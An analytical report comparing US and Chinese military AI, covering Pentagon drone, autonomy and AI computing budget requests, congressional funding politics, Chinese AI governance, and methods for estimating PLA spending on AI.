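# The US-China AI race: military spending, state-directed deployment and regulation compared

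## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of military and economic strength. In the United States, a few large companies build the most capable systems and fund them mostly with their own revenue and investors' money. China's central government does more to direct its AI sector, which *China's AI Policies*, a 2026 survey of both countries' rules, describes as more distributed.

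It is unclear whether these differences steady the rivalry or intensify it. If each country felt safe with what it does best, their unequal strengths could balance. If each instead spends to make up for what it thinks the other does better, each country's spending prompts more by the other. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds.

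An episode that began in September 2025 looks like an example of this. At a parade in Beijing that month, Chinese forces showed drones designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites American officials as saying that the Pentagon then concluded its own programme lagged and pushed defence companies to hurry. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian start-up, began producing similar drones in Ohio, three months early. The parade explains this early start better than it explains the wider buildup, because the Pentagon had already requested money for such systems. In July 2025, Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* reported $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

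American officials often call the US-China competition in AI a race. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast episode, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, and R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, both found the word too simple. Chan's reason is that the two sides want different things. American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental work a person can, while Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) published the opposite view, that Beijing never chose between AGI and adoption and pursues both as a single state-directed project. On Chan's account, ranking the two countries by their best models misses most of what China is trying to do, whereas on Jamestown's, a Chinese lag in models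 is a lag in something Beijing badly wants.

### Four military uses of AI

In this report, military AI means machine-learning software that armed forces use. Such software learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Official budgets often also count the drones that carry the software.

The most routine military use of AI is in office and logistics work. Staff officers use chatbots to summarise regulations or draft memos, and supply units use models to predict which engine parts will wear out. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every branch of the US military to adopt AI. Much of the resulting use will probably be of this kind, since so much military work is office work.

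Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Satellites, radars and intercepted messages produce more material than analysts can look through, and an AI model can search it for targets such as a missile launcher parked under trees. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants many such tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in fields from command and communications to surveillance and targeting. The technology news site The Decoder reports that PLA procurement documents also cover undersea vehicles and sensor networks, with the long-term aim of tracking American submarines worldwide.

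Decision-support systems use the picture analysts have assembled to propose actions, such as which target to strike first or which road a convoy should take, but a commander still chooses. Frenkel and colleagues mention central systems that go through intelligence and quickly recommend targets for airstrikes. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco single out access to data as critical to making such tools useful. Edelman worries that if a plane goes down and an AI-assisted system had a part in it, officials may be unable to explain what happened and will have less time to talk before someone shoots back.

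An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some tasks without a person directing each one, such as a drone that steers itself home. An autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets without a commander making the final choice. The Decoder describes PLA plans for swarms of drones that would identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently. These plans appear in procurement papers, and the weapons may be years from service or may never arrive.

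### Why a military AI budget has no natural edge

The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw because the most useful models are general. A large language model is trained on an enormous body of text and can then work on whatever text its user supplies. A bank might ask it which loan files look fraudulent, and an army might ask it which intercepted messages mention a bridge. Both can use the same model, each with its own documents, instructions and security.

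A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Using the finished model to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. Edelman noted that the industry now measures the size of data centres by the electricity going into them, up to a gigawatt, rather than by number of chips.

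Access to a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who can use it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an army can run it on its own computers without the developer's permission. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have favoured open release. CSET found signs that the PLA is using language models trained on American chips, so chips sold to a civilian laboratory can indirectly help an army.

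All this makes military AI spending hard to measure. The company that trains a frontier model carries most of the cost, so that cost appears in no defence budget, although the armed forces benefit. The defence budget can also overstate spending on AI. The $13.4 billion in the fiscal 2026 request was spread over the 348 budget lines of Sherman's title. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for undersea systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. That leaves little more than $1 billion for the software that makes them work together. Much of the rest pays for airframes, engines and hulls, and because the category includes remotely operated machines, some of it may pay for drones that a person steers the whole way.

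The count also misses ordinary software. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) described an inventory of Pentagon AI projects that left out classified work and everything in the operations and maintenance accounts, which cover day-to-day running costs, because the department could not yet track AI in that much detail. The department still buys software out of general funds, and a writer in War on the Rocks warned in 2026 that command software without its own budget line risks losing its money to training, flight hours and maintenance. Researchers at Brookings instead counted federal contracts, which avoids relying on budget labels but misses whatever agencies build with their own staff.

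### Who decides in each country

The president, the Pentagon and Congress share control of US military policy and spending. The president sets policy and sends Congress a budget request each year. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) draws up the military part of the request and buys the equipment and services. Congress controls the money. Its armed services committees write the yearly authorisation act, which approves programmes and attaches conditions, and its appropriations committees write the bills that provide the funds. These conditions can restrict money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), one Senate draft would restrict the defence secretary's travel money and the funds of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's office for drones and autonomy, until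 the Pentagon hands over reports that earlier acts required.

American AI companies decide more than military suppliers usually do. They choose which models to build and fund the work largely with private money. Developers of closed models also set the terms on which anyone, including the armed forces, can use them.

In China, the Communist Party leadership has authority over both the government and the army. Xi Jinping heads the Party and also chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the PLA. Civilian policy goes through the State Council, China's cabinet. For example, the State Council addressed *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the plan usually called AI Plus, to all provincial governments and to every ministry and commission under its authority.

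Below that level, several offices divide the work, and Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the main ones. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, leads on AI Plus and matters a great deal for compute and data. The Ministry of Science and Technology concentrates on strategy and has served as the office of a Party commission on science since a 2023 reorganisation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and co-signs the AI regulations of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Sheehan also mentions a coordinating role that Beijing never made public and whose workings are unclear, which is a reason for caution about describing the system as centrally controlled. Eight bodies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026),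 including the education ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies.

Chinese provinces and cities act on their own initiative as well as carrying out central orders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, when central and local governments both launched schemes to speed up the industry, with heavy investment and very little regulation.

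The civilian and military chains meet in military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian companies, universities and technology serve military needs, and the reverse. It is hard to establish how well the policy works. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of PLA contracts, CSET found that state-owned enterprises still lead in AI-related defence procurement, but that newer private firms supply a substantial share, as do some research institutions with no well-documented links to the defence sector. CSET could not tell whether the policy had brought them in. They may simply have wanted the business, as Anduril does in the United States, where the Pentagon also relies on start-ups but has no comparable doctrine.

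### Request, appropriation and money spent

Figures for American military AI come from different stages of the budget process, and headlines mix them up. In a budget request, the president asks Congress for money for a fiscal year, which starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. An appropriation is a law that lets the Pentagon commit a given sum, which the authorisation act alone does not do. Officials then sign contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work is done, sometimes years later. The amount appropriated can therefore be much larger than the amount paid out so far. For example, Congress provided about $152 billion for defence in a 2025 law, and much of it remained available in 2026, according to War on the Rocks.

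That 2025 money came through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, outside the yearly appropriations bills. If Congress has not finished those bills when the fiscal year begins, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near last year's level, apart from listed exceptions. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a 3 December briefing by the law firm Akin, reported that the current resolution would expire on 11 December and that the White House was already preparing for an extension to the end of March.

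A large budget request can go months without being enacted, as the fiscal 2027 request for the DAWG has. Of the $54.6 billion requested, $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that the White House budget director now considers reconciliation unlikely to succeed.

Evidence about the PLA has a similar weakness, but earlier in the procurement process. A request for proposals shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it or what the PLA paid.

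### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council issues its New Generation AI Development Plan, which sets the goal of world leadership by 2030.
- October 2022: the United States imposes export controls, limits on selling specified goods abroad, on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to the best American ones.
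- August 2025: the State Council issues AI Plus, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030.
- April 2026: the Pentagon sends Congress its fiscal 2027 request, which DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts at $1.5 trillion in all.
- May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: they meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
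- November 2026: they meet in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

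## How the US military AI budget is requested, approved and counted

For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for national defence. The Pentagon would get $1.45 trillion of it, 44 per cent more than the $1.01 trillion it had in fiscal 2026. Most of the rest would go to nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. According to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's share would be discretionary money, which Congress grants in its yearly appropriations bills. The other $350 billion would be mandatory money from a reconciliation bill.

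Most of the increase for drones and AI is in the $350 billion, which depends on a bill that Congress had not passed by late November. A Chinese planner who treated the request as approved funding would expect American drone spending to multiply within a year, and might respond to money that the Pentagon never receives.

### What the drone money would buy

DAWG, an office the Pentagon set up in 2025, would receive $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had in fiscal 2026. That would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular request, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the Pentagon's research and development lines. DAWG would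 receive about a sixth of the $343.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service counts for research, development and testing across the department.

Part of the jump comes from how the Pentagon counts. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) describes the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request as a "multi-year investment", whereas the $225.9 million was the plan for a single year. The line also includes work that other offices used to pay for. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. One older line, for developing unmanned systems common to several services, had $1 billion in fiscal 2026 and would fall to $37 million, so some of its work has probably moved. But the $53.6 billion does not cover all unmanned efforts, because the Pentagon asked for about $21 billion more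 for drones and defences against them in other parts of the budget.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the Pentagon's $53.6 billion Drone Dominance request into five parts.

| Part | $ billion | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | 31% | Unmanned aircraft, boats, undersea craft and ground vehicles |
| Counter-drone | 14.4 | 27% | Interceptors, and fixed and mobile defences, at more than 250 sites |
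| Contested logistics | 13.5 | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport, to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% | Software and interfaces that let drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | 8% | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is mainly for software. It would fund mission control, tests of the software on real drones, and what the Pentagon calls intent-based tasking, in which an operator sets a goal and the machines work out the steps. By this count, AI software is about a twelfth of the request, and the rest is for vehicles, air defence, supply and people.

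Software's true share is probably higher, since the price of a drone includes the software on board and the Pentagon does not separate the two. If, for illustration, software made up a fifth of the cost of every drone and counter-drone system, that would add about $6 billion and bring software to a fifth of the total. Even then, most of the $53.6 billion would not be for AI.

The whole sum is in the research and development account, although nearly a third of it would buy equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget in April, defended this to DefenseScoop by saying that drones now change within weeks and that research money lets the office buy and adapt small batches, whereas a normal purchase would commit it to one design. Anyone who looks for American drone purchases only in the procurement budget will therefore miss most of this increase.

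The Pentagon's *Overview* lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones. Together they bring the request to $74.6 billion, which fits the $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's headline. This total already includes the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, with $39.2 billion in the first figure and $14.4 billion in the second, so adding it again would count the same money twice.

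Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's "$50 billion" is almost certainly also the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, rounded. On 14 October he said that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, to support a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he was describing part of the $350 billion reconciliation request, and Drone Dominance is the only item for autonomous systems in that request close to that size.

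### The separate request for AI computing

The Pentagon also wants its own data centres. It now buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in scattered clusters as separate offices need them, and it considers this wasteful. Press reports have variously put the cost of the replacement at $46 billion, nearly $30 billion and $4.2 billion. The $46 billion figure is the full request, and the other two are parts of it.

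An attachment to the *Mandatory Budget Overview* lists every budget line in the $350 billion. Under "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure" it has three entries:

- $29.5 billion for equipment, under the Office of the Secretary;
- $4.2 billion for equipment, under the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs military networks;
- $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance, also under DISA.

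Together they total $46.0 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers the first entry. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers the second and notes that this line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. DefenseScoop also linked the new computing money to a National Security Investment Fund, which shares a budget line with the $29.5 billion but has a separate $1 billion in the attachment.

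The equipment money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, cleared for secret intelligence and filled with GPUs and supercomputers. The full plan adds regional centres beside the main military commands, in the United States and abroad, and computers in containers that units could take into the field. The Pentagon describes all this as government-owned. Most of it would be, but the request also includes some capacity that contractors would own and run. Intelligence agencies would share the system.

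The Pentagon's widest AI figure, $58.5 billion, covers AI and a long-running effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Nearly four-fifths of this request is the $46 billion for computing, most of it for buildings and machines. Only the remaining $12.5 billion resembles what most people would mean by military AI. It includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office systems, $2.2 billion for research, and $2.3 billion for two command systems. One of those systems is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI tool for helping commanders decide.

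The best figure for drones and AI combined, without double counting, is the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon lists for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in its reconciliation request. It consists of Drone Dominance, the $46 billion for computing, $2.4 billion for a classified project called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $500 million for demonstration projects that would automate jobs such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. The figure excludes all spending in the regular budget.

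### Fiscal 2025 and 2026 compared

For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $3.1 billion for counter-drone work in addition to the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop. For fiscal 2027, it requested $20.6 billion for counter-drone work, nearly seven times as much, and $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, about four times as much. Without the new Drone Dominance line, those requests are $6.2 billion and $14.8 billion. The counter-drone request still doubled, but the request for autonomous systems rose by only a tenth, more slowly than the Pentagon's discretionary budget as a whole. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may have moved some existing drone work into the new line, but it suggests that most of the growth in drone spending depends on reconciliation.

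The Pentagon had not yet grouped its money under these headings in fiscal 2025, so that year has to be compared line by line. The *R-1* lists what each research line received in 2025 and 2026 and what the Pentagon is requesting for 2027. These are some of the lines closest to AI and autonomy, in millions of dollars.

| Research line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, regular request | 2027, reconciliation request |
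|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 0 | 225.9 | 1,000.0 | 53,599.7 |
| Alpha-1 (the line for the AI demonstration projects) | 48.5 | 645.9 | 969.8 | 500.0 |
| Chief Digital and AI Office, demonstration | 330.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Joint command and control development | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 | 0 |
| Counter-drone task force, development | 0 | 6.5 | 580.3 | 0 |
| Army research lines with "artificial intelligence" in the title | 52.0 | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |

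Changes in a single budget line can mislead, because work can move from one line to another. The Chief Digital and AI Office appears to have lost almost all its demonstration money in 2026, while Alpha-1 grew by more than that amount, most likely because the work moved there. Together, the two lines rose from $379 million in 2025 to $660 million in 2026, and would reach about $1.5 billion in 2027. The Army's three AI research lines end in the 2027 request. That work has probably moved to lines with other names, since the Army would be unlikely to give up AI research in a year of record AI spending.

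These regular budget lines have grown from a small base, some of them quickly. They are a better guide to the direction of American military AI than the $54.6 billion because they do not depend on a special law. However, they measure only funding, and the Pentagon has trouble accounting for how it spends its money. It failed its ninth audit in November, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), and hopes to pass one in 2028.

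### What Congress has offered

A reconciliation bill begins with a budget resolution, in which the House and Senate agree how much each committee may spend. The committees can write the bill only after that. In July, House Republicans proposed a resolution with $60 billion for defence, $290 billion less than the White House wanted. The House adopted it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*).

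Even the $60 billion would add little to AI funding. MeriTalk reported that the House meant it largely for replacing munitions and paying for current conflicts. If Congress instead spent all of it on drones and AI, the money would cover less than three-fifths of the $102.5 billion.

The appropriations committees could put the drone money into the regular budget, and they have done so to a small extent. House appropriators approved $1 billion for DAWG, matching the regular request, and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's defence against small drones. They called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

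Senate appropriators went further, offering $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill. That includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the task force. They spread these funds across the services, so DAWG might not control all of its share. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee moved nearly $69 billion in all from the reconciliation request into its bill, but much of that went to munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft.

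The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it flexibility for large one-time investments in new technology, according to MeriTalk's summary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* responds that companies invest in factories when they expect orders every year, and that a single large payment doesn't give them that assurance. It also reports that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence funds.

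The Pentagon's argument is stronger for data centres than for drones. Building a data centre is largely a one-time cost, although the $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance suggests that some costs will recur every year. If drones change within weeks, as Whitney said, the armed forces will have to keep replacing them, which a one-time payment cannot fund for long.

Another weakness of reconciliation money is that a continuing resolution does not renew the programmes it funds. The *R-1* shows that DAWG's $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 came entirely from the 2025 reconciliation law, so DAWG began fiscal 2027 with no regular funding for a continuing resolution to extend. Unless Congress made an exception, DAWG has had to rely on whatever remained of the earlier funding or on money from other accounts.

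### Where the money stood after the November elections

The yearly defence authorisation act would not settle the matter, since it provides no money. The House version, passed on 22 July, would authorise $1.15 trillion for national defence, which matches the regular request and leaves out the $350 billion. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on whether to begin debating its own version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's version also leaves out the $350 billion, and it would allow the Pentagon to create a separate command for autonomous systems.

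Even in the regular budget, the House Armed Services Committee cut nearly $137 million from research on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The cut is small, but the programme competes directly with the drones China showed in its 2025 parade.

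The elections made the reconciliation bill much less likely. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, after which Republicans can no longer pass such a bill alone. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to advance the $350 billion "IMMEDIATELY", and Hegseth called that sum a minimum. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen". He added that any bill still possible would have to be smaller and deal with the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Such a bill would leave little room for drones or data centres.

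Opposition within the president's party had surfaced by June, when *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted another defence reconciliation bill would pass. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that by November some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. Pentagon officials have acknowledged that, without the full $350 billion, they may have to move some priorities into the regular budget or delay them until fiscal 2028.

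In mid-November Congress had not finished the regular defence bills either, and the White House was preparing an extension to March, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. If Congress settles on a figure between those of the House and Senate appropriators, DAWG will get between $1 billion and about $4 billion for fiscal 2027. That is a small fraction of the $54.6 billion, but still four to eighteen times what the office had the year before. The outlook for the AI data centres is worse, because the Pentagon put the whole $46 billion into the reconciliation request.

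## How China's military AI spending is estimated

China announces its total defence budget each March but publishes no figure for military AI. The 2026 budget is 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), 7 per cent more than in 2025, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). For some years China has also told the United Nations how it divided the money between personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment took 42.4 per cent in 2024, the highest share on record, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a running analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Because China doesn't itemise its military research budget as the Pentagon does, analysts have to estimate AI spending from contracts or from estimates of the whole budget.

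### What the official budget leaves out

Outside analysts agree that the PLA costs more than the official total. CSIS says the omissions include some military research, parts of the space programme and some costs of provincial bases. The total also omits the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, whose central budget was about $25 billion in 2025. But it includes a few items that many other countries fund outside their defence budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

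China's official military budget for 2025 was about $247 billion. CSIS quotes estimates of $335.5 billion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, both more than a third higher than the official figure.

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that China spent between $304 billion and $377 billion on its military in 2024, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion. A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated between $330 billion and $450 billion, according to *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024). China raised its budget between the two reports, so the lower estimate almost certainly reflects a change of method.

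The Pentagon's latest estimate puts $73 billion to $146 billion of China's military spending outside the announced budget, and some of that is research. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) puts that research at about $35 billion in 2024. If 5% of it went to AI, that would be about $1.7 billion, slightly more than the best-known estimate of the PLA's total spending on AI equipment.

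Some state spending on AI is never counted as military spending. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the budget document containing China's 2026 defence figure also promised more state investment in AI, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, all of which the PLA wants.

### Counting contracts

The best-known estimate is CSET's. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published between April and November 2020. They worked out AI spending in five steps:

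1. They took the 18,354 notices that announced public contracts for equipment, including software.
2. They searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches.
3. They removed 180 matches that had little to do with AI, such as education contracts that contained the word "learning". That left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the 18,354.
4. They estimated the PLA's equipment budget at $86 billion, by applying equipment's 41 per cent share in 2017 to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion.
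5. They took 1.9 per cent of the $86 billion, which gives $1.6 billion a year.

The last step is the weakest, because 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the notices, and its share of the money could be quite different. Each contract counts once, whether it is for a ship's engine or an alarm. The AI contracts in the set ranged from $1,300 for an "intelligent" alarm to $3 million for software to manage drone data. If AI contracts were worth half as much on average as other equipment contracts, the estimate would fall to $0.8 billion.

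Fedasiuk and colleagues call the $1.6 billion a floor, which is too strong for a figure that could fall by half in this way. Only 205 of the 343 contracts gave a price, and those prices add up to $49 million, so the estimate is about 33 times the spending they could see. (A note in the report gives the same sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which is about ten times too much.)

The estimate also depends on whose contracts are used to calculate the AI share. PLA service branches, such as the navy and air force, awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned arms companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. About one in 20 of the service branches' contracts was for AI, and applying that share to the same $86 billion would give $4.3 billion. Neither share is clearly better. The service branches buy equipment for use in operations, so their contracts are closer to what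 the equipment budget pays for, but they are a much smaller sample.

Labels are a further problem because Chinese suppliers use the word "intelligent" freely. Just over a third of the 343 contracts were for vehicles, nearly all labelled "intelligent", and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how much machine learning the vehicles used. The Department of Defense similarly found that the AI features displayed at China's main air show in 2024 were either modest or promised for the future.

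Other gaps make the estimate too low:

- **Classified contracts.** The PLA had marked about a quarter of the 66,207 notices confidential or secret, and its largest programmes probably never appear in such notices.
- **Research money.** The method covers purchases of equipment, while much of the spending on a new technology goes into developing it.
- **Free civilian work.** A unit that downloads an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba signs no contract for it.
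- **State firms' own spending.** If an arms company pays to develop target-recognition software and sells it inside a missile, the contract may mention only the missile.

An earlier CSET study concluded that China spent at most $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". Fedasiuk and colleagues paired this with their own figure to give a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The range is easy to misread because the lower figure is a minimum for equipment and the upper one is a maximum for research, two years apart. A full estimate would add equipment and research together.

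"Harnessed Lightning" (2021) concluded that the PLA's AI spending was probably on a par with the American military's. It put American spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Its Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion covers both categories, so the comparable American total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On those figures, American spending could be anywhere from roughly equal to China's to three times as much. An article in Breaking Defense (2021) also put both countries in the "low billions", but it appears to use the same contracts, so it adds little independent support.

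All of this describes 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* still cited the figure in December 2026 as a sign of China's sustained investment in AI. Putting the 2026 budget and the latest equipment share into the same formula would give $2.2 billion, but that assumes AI's share of PLA purchases has stayed at 1.9 per cent since 2020. Anyone making a new estimate would mainly need to find out whether it has.

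### Adjusting for prices

Other analysts estimate the PLA's total spending or total purchases and try to adjust for lower prices in China. They usually use purchasing-power adjustment, which converts yuan into dollars according to what the money buys in each country. For example, Fravel and colleagues found that a Chinese sergeant earned about 7,300 yuan a month in 2024, or $1,014 at the market exchange rate, while an American of the same rank earned about $2,730. At those rates of pay, 2.7 yuan buys as much of a sergeant's time as one dollar.

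The estimate depends heavily on the conversion rate. Below is the value of 100 million yuan at four rates given by Fravel and colleagues. The rate for sergeants is from 2024, and the other three are from 2017, the year of the World Bank price survey the researchers used.

| Rate | Yuan per dollar | Value of 100 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 6.8 | $14.7 million |
| Purchasing power, whole economy | 4.2 | $23.8 million |
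| Purchasing power, sergeants' pay | 2.7 | $37.0 million |
| Purchasing power, machinery and equipment | 9.3 | $10.8 million |

For machinery, the adjustment lowers the estimate of Chinese spending. Labor and construction are cheap in China, but its advanced equipment often depends on imported parts and machine tools, and developing a domestic substitute can cost more than buying the original abroad. Fravel and colleagues mention advanced AI chips as one such import. Converting the PLA's spending on AI computers at the whole-economy rate would therefore probably overstate it, perhaps by a factor of two. The World Bank's machinery rate is an average for machinery of all kinds, so it may not fit small drones.

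The highest estimates of Chinese defence spending depend heavily on these adjustments. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated it at $711 billion for 2022, close to the American budget of $742 billion, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. Fravel and colleagues argue that estimates of this size wrongly apply whole-economy rates to advanced weapons and add items from outside the defence budget for China but not for the United States, where veterans' benefits alone cost $369 billion. Using separate rates for people, operations and equipment, and counting the same categories for both countries, they estimate that China spent $471 billion in 2024 and the United States $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

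They also point out that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than $700 billion a year should buy. But a fleet takes decades to build, so a recent jump in spending would barely show in it. Their objection to the exchange rates is more convincing.

The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates only equipment spending. It puts PLA procurement in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The group estimates that China's procurement spending passed the Pentagon's in 2022, by about $3 billion.

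The Group's founder, Jackie Deal, says it estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems instead of converting Chinese spending into dollars, the Hindustan Times reported. For example, if a Chinese shipyard built a frigate for the equivalent of $400 million and an American yard would charge $1 billion for a similar ship, the Group's method would count $1 billion.

The $158 billion is therefore an estimate of the value of what the PLA received, although headlines describe it as what China spent. China's own figures imply much lower spending. Equipment took 42.4 per cent of the official 2024 budget, which is about $98 billion at the market rate or about $76 billion at the machinery rate in the table. Purchases outside the official budget may explain part of the gap, and high American prices probably explain much more of it. The Group's figure would rise if American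 shipyards raised their prices, even if China bought nothing extra. It also depends on correctly matching Chinese systems with comparable American ones.

Some of the published criticism does not address Deal's method. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that other researchers object to purchasing-power comparisons, but Deal says she did not use them. The press also quoted Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, who warns that analysts inflate the Chinese threat, but his remark comes from a June 2022 paper.

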